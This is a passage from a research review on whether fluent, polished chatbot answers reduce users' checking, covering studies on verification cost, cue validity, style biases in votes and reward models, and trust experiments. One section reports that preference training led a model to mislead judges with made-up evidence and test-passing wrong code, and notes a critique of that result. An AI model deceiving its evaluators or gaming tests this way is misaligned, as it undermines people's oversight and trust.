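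In Huang and colleagues' model, a slight difference in how well two employees spot errors can lead one to do the work herself and the other to hand everything to the AI. This result doesn't require anyone to be biased or to have misjudged the AI. Even if polish has no effect, some employees skip verification because it isn't worth their while, though it would be worth their employer's, since the employer bears losses that they don't. For example, a housing officer who uses a chatbot to advise tenants may bear only $100 of the $400 cost of a wrong answer. With the other figures from the tenant's case, checking is worth her while only if she thinks the chance of a wrong answer is more than one in eight.

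### What checks cost in practice

The $10 figure was a guess, but researchers have measured how long some kinds of check take. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three short articles about threatened animals. Each person judged fifteen answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. A language model wrote the wrong answers, and the researchers edited them to match the correct ones in format and level of detail so that readers couldn't spot them by appearance.

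One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third read an explanation by a language model, which the instructions described as a different AI that would judge whether the answer was correct and explain why.

| Help with checking | Seconds per judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
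|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The times cover correct judgments only. The last column is calculated from the two before it, given that three in ten answers were wrong. It agrees with the researchers' finding that people who read AI explanations were significantly worse at spotting errors. This doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because those people also accepted nearly all the correct answers, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

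The AI explanation reduced *c* by 45% compared with the full article, but it reduced *d* by about the same proportion. The estimated error rate at which a check becomes worthwhile depends on *c* divided by *d*, so it was about the same for both. Readers did best with the matching paragraphs, which let them check faster than the full article did and catch at least as many errors.

People may not notice this. Those who read the explanations rated the work less demanding than those with the full article did (9.5 against 11.6 out of 20) and were just as confident in their judgments. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more (5.4 against 4.1 out of 7). An explanation that is easy to read may therefore lower the reader's estimate of how often the AI is wrong, as well as the effort of checking. But the model was told to justify each answer, though it sometimes disagreed with wrong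 ones, so the explanations gave people an argument as well as something easy to read. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

By the same calculation, people who used the matching paragraphs rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% of people who used the full article. The formula leaves out this risk that a check will lead someone to reject a right answer, and a fuller version would subtract the expected loss. The participants had to judge every answer, and the researchers excluded those who rarely opened the supporting information. The study therefore measures the effort of checking once someone has decided to check, and gives little evidence of how many people would check unprompted.

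Experiments from before chatbots were widely used come closer to that decision. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked why earlier studies had found that AI explanations don't stop people accepting wrong answers. They suspected that people use an explanation only when doing so takes less effort than the alternatives. When the task was harder, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

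Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people would pay to avoid the effort, using cognitive effort discounting. In this method, people choose between a demanding task for more money and an easier one for less, and the amount they give up measures how much they value avoiding the effort. Participants gave up money for the AI's help on a harder task and for explanations that were easier to understand. They conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

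This is the best evidence that something like the calculation affects what people do with AI output. It also supports the idea that clarity can encourage checking, since people overrelied more when the explanations were harder to understand. That is compatible with the study by Irons and colleagues, because some easy-to-read explanations help a person test an answer, while others only make it seem right. The reply the tenant received would have helped her test the rule if it had quoted the line about short fixed terms. The heading and the friendly offer of a letter only made the rule look settled.

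### When ease makes people more careful

Ease may also make people think they are good at judging claims, which could make them more willing to try. Fort and Shulman examined this idea in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), an online experiment with 1,019 people. Some participants read an article about regulating technology, written in either difficult words (roughly university level) or simple ones (roughly the level of a 13- or 14-year-old). Others had to name either two technology leaders, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. Everyone then judged whether each of 20 statements was true; 12 were false. Finally, they answered questions about how well they understood current issues.

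People who had the easier task reported more ease, and people who reported more ease felt they understood current issues better. Those who felt better informed were slightly better at telling true statements from false ones. Fort and Shulman conclude that ease can build confidence, and that confidence can make people more discerning. If so, the third link in the argument about polish could work in the opposite direction, with smooth text encouraging thought.

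The effects are too small to support strong conclusions. The easier task increased people's ease and confidence, which in turn improved accuracy by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. Ease without the gain in confidence had no detectable effect on accuracy. Greater ease and confidence also made people slightly more inclined to call any statement true, as the worry about polish would predict. Fort and Shulman measured confidence after the true-or-false test, so people may have felt more capable because the test had gone well. They acknowledge this and advise scepticism until someone establishes which came first.

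The ease also came from an earlier task and not from the statements, so participants were more like a renter who has just filled in a simple online form than one reading a smooth reply. Still, a reader who feels capable may think she is more likely to find an error (a higher *d*), that checking will be less trouble (a lower *c*), or that she would already have noticed anything wrong (a lower *p*). The first two beliefs would lead to more checking and the third to less, but Fort and Shulman did not measure whether anyone looked anything up.

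### Calculation or feeling

People don't work out 0.02 × 0.8 × 400 before sending a letter. For a claim that takes four seconds to read, the calculation would usually take more effort than it saved. The question is whether people behave roughly as if they had done it, or go by a feeling that may have nothing to do with it.

Readers may rely on a feeling instead of calculating whether checking is worth the effort. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, a theoretical paper on language models, review research that treats thinking as a limited resource. In that work, the value of a computation is how much it is likely to improve a decision, minus the time and effort it takes. They describe a 2024 model by Callaway and colleagues of how people search their memory. In this model, the feeling of knowing, which is the sense that one knows a name and could recall it, helps people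 keep searching when they are likely to succeed and stop when they aren't. On that view, people don't need to calculate their chance of success because the feeling already reflects it.

A substitute like this is only as good as the experience behind it. Oh and Gobet also describe a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which people learn which way of thinking suits which kind of problem. This learning needs feedback, which the tenant may never get. Her feeling may therefore still reflect years when most well-written answers about rent came from people who knew the subject.

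People probably use both feeling and calculation to decide whether to check. If they went only by feeling, paying them more for a good result shouldn't have reduced overreliance in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, since the bonus did not change the AI's answers. If they only calculated, those who judged the logic puzzles shouldn't have rethought a conclusion less because it matched a shortcut. The feeling may supply the estimate of error, while the stakes and the effort determine how much doubt is enough to make someone check. Testing this conjecture would mean varying both the polish of an answer and how much a mistake matters in the same experiment.

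Even strong doubt may not lead to action. Holford and co-authors at the University of Essex argue that theories of reasoning explain how people detect their own errors but do not explain well enough how they decide to correct them. They propose that this decision also depends on the expected value of making the correction, so a person may know that something is wrong and leave it. Emotion could matter too. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos describe the feelings of rightness, error and uncertainty that start deliberation as having an emotional side. A formula with four numbers does not represent that side.

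A reader's feeling about an answer is less likely to reflect the stakes than anything else that bears on whether to check. A renter who asks about notice periods out of curiosity and one who has 65 days to find a flat read the same sentence with the same ease. The second has far more reason to call and check, but this affects her decision only if she thinks about what a mistake would mean for her while the chatbot is offering to write the letter.

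## Why polish says little about whether an AI answer is right

The tenant found the 90-day rule easy to read, and that would have been a fair sign that it was true if smooth sentences about renting were true more often than clumsy ones. Some psychologists think ease is usually a fair sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that people can reasonably rely on it as long as most of the statements they meet are true, because familiar statements, which are easier to read, will then mostly be true too. Hertwig and three co-authors made a similar case for memory in 2008. People tend to recognise the names of large cities faster than those of small ones, so someone guessing which of two cities is larger can do better than chance by picking the name she recognised first.

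Both arguments depend on a cue being correlated with what people use it to judge. Recognition speed helps people judge which city is larger only because they hear about large cities more often. Polish used to be evidence of accuracy in a similar way, because an edited housing leaflet had probably also been checked by someone who knew the notice periods. A model can now produce polished text without an editor, so it is unclear how much evidence of accuracy polish still provides.

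### Cue validity in numbers

Cue validity is how well a surface feature separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human writers produce 1,000 texts about renting and 200 of them contain a mistake. They polish 640 of the 800 correct texts (80%) and 60 of the 200 wrong ones (30%). Then 60 of the 700 polished texts are wrong (8.6%), compared with 140 of the 300 unpolished ones (47%). A reader would be sensible to trust the polished texts more, and she could pick up the habit without calculating these rates.

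Now suppose a language model writes the 1,000 texts, makes 200 mistakes and polishes everything. Polish no longer tells the reader anything, and the chance that a polished text is wrong is the same 20% as for any other. The model doesn't have to polish every text for this to happen. It only has to polish right and wrong ones equally often, as a formula for the odds makes clear:

odds that a polished text is wrong = odds that any text is wrong × (share of wrong texts with polish ÷ share of correct texts with polish)

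For the human writers, the odds are (200 ÷ 800) × (0.30 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.094, which is a probability of 8.6%. For the model, the second fraction is 1, so the odds stay at 200 ÷ 800.

Someone who still assumes an error rate of 8.6% when the model is wrong 20% of the time underestimates the risk by more than half. The tenant should call the advice service at either rate, because a call is worthwhile for her once the chance of error exceeds about 3%. The housing officer's threshold is 12.5%, so an officer who assumes 8.6% would skip a call that is worth making at 20%.

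The same assumption can also make a reader too suspicious. If a better model polishes everything but makes a mistake in only 5% of its answers, a reader who assumes 8.6% overestimates the risk, although she can learn as little from polish as before. An uninformative cue therefore doesn't by itself produce excessive trust. Readers misjudge the risk when they apply one group of writers' error rate to another, and they can end up trusting too much or too little.

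### Job applications after language models

Economists have observed a written cue losing its value. Michael Spence proposed in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for such a signal in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score nearly a million proposals from before ChatGPT, mostly on how closely the worker had tailored the text to the job.

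Before ChatGPT, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's score as much as a $25.67 cut in price. This was reasonable, because among the workers they hired, each extra point on an 18-point scale went with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. The score seems to have predicted success largely because it reflected effort. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and also did better on the job.

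In the sample from after March 2024, the score no longer predicted the rating. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before language models, and the AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. Employers had noticed the change to some extent and gave the score less weight, but they still valued a standard deviation at $14.85, which is 58% of the earlier figure. Galdin and Silbert could observe ratings only for workers who were hired, which makes comparisons between scores and ratings less certain.

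The proposals' scores varied more after language models arrived than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference was no longer very informative. This failure differs slightly from the one in the invented example, where everything was equally polished.

Galdin and Silbert also scored relevance and general writing quality, but even before language models, employers were not willing to pay a detectable amount for those. They paid for signs that the worker had read the job post, so the study is less about polish than about tailoring. In the tenant's case, a heading and correct grammar would correspond to general writing quality. A reply that worked through her own dates would correspond to tailoring, because a human adviser would have to look at her lease to write it. A chatbot can produce such a reply without having found the right rule.

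Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around the launch of its writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between proposal and job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51.8%. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. It appeared within a month, which seems too soon for many of them to have learned from jobs that went badly. They may just have noticed that the applications had changed. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

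It is unclear how much harm the lost signal did. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signal, in which employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These are estimates from a model fitted to data from before language models. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool came out, but different workers may have been getting the jobs.

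### How training can reward style

Developers first train a base model to predict large quantities of text, then post-train it to behave like an assistant. Much of a chatbot's recognisable style comes from this second stage. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had models continue the same human-written openings before and after post-training. An AI-text detector flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'.

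The comparison does not separate the effects of the different parts of post-training. One part, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is an obvious way for a chatbot to pick up a style. People rate the chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters prefer a certain style, the chatbot will tend to acquire it, and may use it as readily for wrong answers as for right ones.

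Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much style affects raters by giving models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers marked a subset more carefully. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every kind of answer, but they missed more in assertive ones. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a style instruction, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although good answers may simply seem more assertive.

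Style was related to accuracy in that experiment. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language, but the crowdworkers' error counts hardly varied with complexity. Tone did affect their counts, but in the wrong direction, since the cautious answers contained fewer errors. This was partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Those models are now old, but people's votes still vary with style. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. They controlled for model, length, layout and language. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary went with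 16.8% higher odds.

These are associations, so bold text may not have caused any of the votes. They are also modest, as is the length-related bias that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found in another set of human preferences. But small advantages can matter to developers competing for rank. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for all the style features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

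Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the ranking adjusted for style measured ability any better than the unadjusted one. If style were pure noise, removing it should help, so voters may be responding partly to something useful, such as bold type on the one number they need. But the site's operators acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead.

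Researchers also use language models to judge other models' answers, and these AI judges may be a bigger reason than human raters that formatted answers win. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people who compared 30 pairs of answers chose the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, a rate that chance could easily produce in 60 verdicts. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the reward models used in training often favour needless jargon and extra length that adds no information. If developers optimise for scores like these, chatbots may end up giving more polished answers than their users want.

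*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an alarming effect of preference training, though it concerns persuasion more than polish. People judged answers that a model gave before and after the training, with three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each computer program. The training barely improved accuracy, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2% on the reading questions when the reward model was built from public votes, and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs when the reward was for passing two simple tests.

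Ease of reading does not explain this well. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the original model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They convinced people because they passed the few tests people thought to run. On the reading questions, the trained model made up better evidence and contradicted itself less. Judges used the full three minutes on those questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In the checking formula, *d*, the chance that a check finds the error, had fallen, but the amount of checking had not.

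The result is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the three settings and could not reproduce the effect there. In a version of the article on LessWrong, an online forum, they add that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but the size of its effect under ordinary training is unknown.

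Even if preference training led a model to polish its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, polish would be only a weak warning sign. Suppose the model polishes 90% of its wrong answers and 80% of its correct ones. With 20% of answers wrong overall, a polished answer would be wrong 22% of the time. A reader would need to know these two shares to tell whether polish is related to correctness, but none of the work on votes or reward models measures them. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues comes closest, and its results differed for complexity and tone.

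### Whether AI text is easier to read

The worry about polish also depends on AI text being easier to process than what people would otherwise read. Markowitz found in 2024 that GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers used simpler language than the summaries the papers' own authors wrote. That comparison covered only the text, so it helps to ask readers how easy they find it as well.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words each. Both passages continued the same text, one in the original author's words and the other in GPT-4o's. Participants found the human passage easier to read only about 30% of the time. The researchers had removed the formatting, so this difference came from the wording and not from headings or lists.

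Participants also had to say which passage a person had written, and they tended to pick the one they found easier, which was usually the model's. Those who received no feedback were right 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Those who learned the correct answer after each pair reached 65.1% and relied less on ease. How often people used AI made no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that exposure to smooth text does not teach people what smoothness indicates unless they are also told when they are wrong.

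The evidence from eye movements is more mixed. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) describes a Danish experiment in which twelve adults read passages by Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, and imitations by Microsoft's Copilot. Their eyes rested for less time on each point in the imitations, which usually means easier reading. But their pupils were larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals, which can mean harder work or closer attention. The experiment included only twelve readers and one chatbot, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for other models.

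All three comparisons support the idea that AI text is easier to read than an academic summary, a page of Kierkegaard or an assortment of Czech prose. The tenant's alternative was a government page or a forum thread, so these comparisons may not apply there. People also don't seem to reward ease of reading when they vote, because standard readability formulas added little to the predictions in the French data. A doctoral project at Utrecht University is examining whether ease of reading makes some wording more convincing, and will compare human and AI texts.

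### Error rates and stated confidence

Since the tenant can't judge from an answer's polish how likely it is to be wrong, she needs to know how often chatbots get questions like hers wrong. That rate depends on the subject, on whether the chatbot searches the web and on whether it may decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows how much declining matters. On a test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. An older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong because it almost never declined. Neither error rate applies to a tenancy question in 2026, because newer models have replaced both and few renters ask questions chosen for their difficulty.

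Ross's test for the Tenants' Union is closer to her situation, and two of the three chatbots in it made the same mistake as hers. Three chatbots are too few to establish an error rate, but the result suggests that chatbots could be wrong about short fixed terms in New South Wales far more often than they are on average, since a common rule is easily mistaken for a universal one.

A chatbot's stated confidence is more informative than its tone. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI researchers asked models to attach a percentage to each answer. Answers with higher percentages were correct more often, but the models were right less often than the percentages implied. The tenant could ask for a percentage almost as easily as she could type "are you sure?", and it might help her choose which of several answers to look into first. It would not settle whether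 to call about this one, because even a chatbot that claimed 95% and was right 95% of the time would be wrong one time in twenty, which is above her threshold of about 3%.

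## Experiments that change the wording, length or layout of AI answers

Polish doesn't indicate whether the 90-day rule is correct, but it may still make the tenant more confident in it. Researchers can test this by showing people different versions of the same answer, then asking how likely it is to be right or observing whether they follow it. Several groups have run such experiments since 2024, mostly with trivia and exam questions. They have varied how long an answer is, how sure it sounds and what comes with it, but rarely how easy it is to read.

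### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States judge answers from three language models. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions in specialist subjects or trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Subtracting that probability from one gives the reader's estimated error rate, the *p* in the checking formula.

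In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote without special instructions, and they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' text left out most of the information about likely errors that those probabilities contained.

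In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence (from "I am not sure" to "I am sure") with three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The rest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. People trusted answers more when they sounded surer and when they were longer.

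Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Compared with the hypothesis of no difference, the Bayes factor was 25 for long explanations raising confidence more than short ones, and over 100 for short explanations raising it more than the barest answers. But the longer versions did not help people spot errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest answers, and the Bayes factor favoured no real difference.

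This is good evidence that longer answers lead readers to estimate a lower error rate without good reason, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ease of reading. A 115-word explanation takes more work to read than a nine-word answer, so if people had judged by ease alone, the barest version should have done best. They were probably responding to the amount of argument. One long explanation in the "not sure" style, about two carts that collide and stick together, opens with doubts but goes on to say that the carts "would indeed have the same velocity". The short version gives a reason for doubt and stops there. The long one also repeats its answer, which may have made it seem truer.

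The participants could check only the explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Doubting the model did not help people who knew little about the subject, since they could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

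Length had a less regular effect in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), where Friedman, Wang and colleagues at the software company SAP had 24 professionals judge ChatGPT's answers to 15 reasoning problems. The problems came from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess job applicants. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers planted errors in seven of the answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They sorted all the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long thirds.

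Friedman and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that people would catch 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. They suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers but not so much that it overwhelms them.

That conclusion depends on only seven wrong answers, two or three at each length, so a single obvious mistake could have produced the peak. The researchers did not set the lengths, so the medium answers may have concerned easier problems. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap: 36% to 71% for medium answers, 13% to 42% for short ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. The statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between people, so even these wide intervals may be too narrow.

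The overall detection rate was low, even though every wrong answer contradicted its own reasoning and a person who guessed would have caught half of them. People accepted most of the short and long wrong answers. Some participants did notice the contradiction, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

### Reasons, links and contradictions

Length may matter mostly because longer answers have room for reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues varied the reasons directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those 13.

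The participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that questioning the chatbot can reassure people more often than it changes their answers.

Opening sources helped more. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by reading the sources.

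The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. So that people would need help, the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. An invented AI named Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Its answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real web pages. The explanations gave supporting details, which did not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Each person saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and links once. They could open the links but not search elsewhere, and nobody told them which answers were right.

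| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, though the increase was smaller when Theta was wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Even without explanations or links, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of difficult questions, for which the wrong answer sounded more plausible.

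The last column is the most relevant to checking, because asking the AI another question is one way to test its answer. The explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask by more than half, even when the answer was wrong. This fits the worry that polish discourages checking, but a bare "yes" also makes most people want to know why, and a person who asks for reasons doesn't necessarily doubt the answer. Nobody saw a reply to their question, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking would have helped.

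Explanations changed people's use of the links much less. When Theta was wrong, people opened at least one link 22.1% of the time with an explanation and 27.9% without one. When it was right, the figures were 25.0% and 28.2%. This effect was not statistically significant, and explanations did not shorten the time people spent on a question. Explanations made people more satisfied, but there is little sign that they made people work less.

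Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When people opened a link to check a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they left the links closed. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people clicked. Even among those who clicked, nearly two thirds of the final answers were wrong, though the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

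When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone to check it. The tenant's reply linked to the state government's renting pages, and if she was like most of these participants, the link reassured her but she didn't open it.

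Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Still, the finding suggests that readers use contradictions as a clue that an answer is wrong.

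Noticing a contradiction may also take time. For her doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (2026), Flores Cruz ran two experiments in which people looked for inconsistencies in passages written by AI. In the first, she varied whether readers believed that a human or an AI had written the passage, or had no author in mind. These beliefs made no significant difference to how many inconsistencies they found, and exploratory analyses suggested that reading comprehension and working memory mattered more. In the second, the text appeared at 100, 300 or 600 words per minute, and people at the slowest speed found significantly more inconsistencies than people at the fastest. Most adults read 200 to 300 words per minute, so the fastest speed would have been a strain.

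Readers shown text slowly and readers shown it quickly did not differ in sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell flawed passages from sound ones. They differed in bias, meaning how readily they reported a problem. In an invented example, fast readers flag 60 of 100 flawed passages and 30 of 100 sound ones, while slow readers flag 70 and 40. The slow readers catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and the usual measure of sensitivity is about 0.78 for both groups. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection, but the results fit at least as well with slower readers being more willing to say that something was wrong.

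That would still help the tenant, because calling the advice service takes so little effort that she can put up with many false alarms. It would help less if she had to spend an afternoon in a law library checking each alarm.

This experiment also counts against a simple version of the idea that difficult text makes readers more wary. The fastest text was presumably the hardest to take in, yet its readers reported fewer problems. Speed is an unusual kind of difficulty, though, because it takes away the time a suspicious reader would need to check the text.

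### Bullet points and headings

Few experiments isolate layout. Friedman and colleagues note that little research has examined how an answer's structure, such as paragraphs or bullet points, affects how people engage with it. Most existing research concerns preferences, such as the French votes that slightly favoured answers with more bold text. A person can prefer a tidy answer without thinking it more accurate or being less inclined to check it.

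Researchers who study belief have usually tried to eliminate layout as a factor. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to their questions varied widely in the number of paragraphs and the use of lists, so they told it to write a single paragraph of at most 180 words. Milička and colleagues likewise removed the formatting from their passages. These choices suited their purposes, but they leave the effects of headings and bullet points almost untested.

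Measures of readability can also mix layout with wording. The Flesch reading ease score, one of the most common, uses only the length of the sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of trust in chatbots, used this score and counted each bullet point as a sentence. Under that rule, splitting one 40-word sentence into four ten-word bullet points raises the score by about 30 points without changing a word. The bullet points may be easier to read, but the score would rise even if they weren't.

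Layout could also either help or hinder checking. Bullet points separate claims, which makes it easier to look up each one. But they also tend to drop words such as "unless" and "because", and a reader could miss an exception for short fixed terms if the list left it out. Finding out which effect is larger would require an experiment that shows people the same words in two layouts.

### The "Fluency Trap" experiment

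Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested the worry about polish most directly. They coined the term "Fluency Trap" for the tendency to trust well-written falsehoods. The researchers recruited 81 people online and excluded anyone who claimed expertise in history, chemistry or physics. Each person read three short passages, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some passages were accurate. The researchers made up the others, inventing a "Hua Dynasty" for the history of silk and a molecule named "Theanine-B" for matcha, and matched them to the accurate passages in length, tone and scholarly style.

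One passage had no added signal, one had a banner labelling it as AI-generated, and one showed the evidence behind it. Without a signal, people rated the fabricated passages 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .43), and Zhang and colleagues take this as confirming the trap.

The result is compatible with the trap, but it doesn't show that fluency had any effect, because every passage was fluent. To find out whether smooth writing made the fabrications believable, the researchers would have needed clumsy versions of the same passages. People who know nothing about Chinese dynasties can't tell from the text that one of them is invented, even if the text is badly written, and the researchers had screened out the people most likely to know.

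The ratings were also close to the middle of the scale. Someone with no idea whether a passage is true might well answer 5 or 6. People who had been misled should have been more certain.

The design makes the comparison weaker still. Zhang and colleagues divided the participants into three groups, and this is what each group saw:

| Group | Silk | Matcha | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No signal, fabricated | AI label, true | Evidence display, true |
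| 2 | AI label, true | Evidence display, fabricated | No signal, true |
| 3 | Evidence display, true | No signal, fabricated | AI label, fabricated |

Among the passages without a signal, the only true one was about quantum computing, and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. The difference between the averages of 5.78 and 6.28 may therefore reflect topic as well as accuracy. If people find claims about tea easier to believe than claims about qubits, that alone could hide an ability to detect fabrication. The ratings also came from different people, since each participant saw only one passage without a signal.

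Some participants' comments support the idea that style influenced them. One described the passages as sounding "believable and well written", and another judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". People aren't always right about why they believed something, but these comments are better evidence of this influence than the average ratings are.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI labels cause readers to discount accurate content, but people rated the true passages higher with the label (6.70) than without it (5.78). The topics differed in this comparison too, since the labelled true passages were about silk and matcha, so the ratings neither confirm nor refute this effect.

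### An evidence display that is always right

The third signal had a much larger effect. It was a sidebar that showed how many of a passage's claims the system had verified (for example, 5 out of 5), the number of sources and some of their names. With the sidebar, people rated the true passages at 8.08 and the fabricated one at 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points, which is very large by the standards of this research (d = 1.82).

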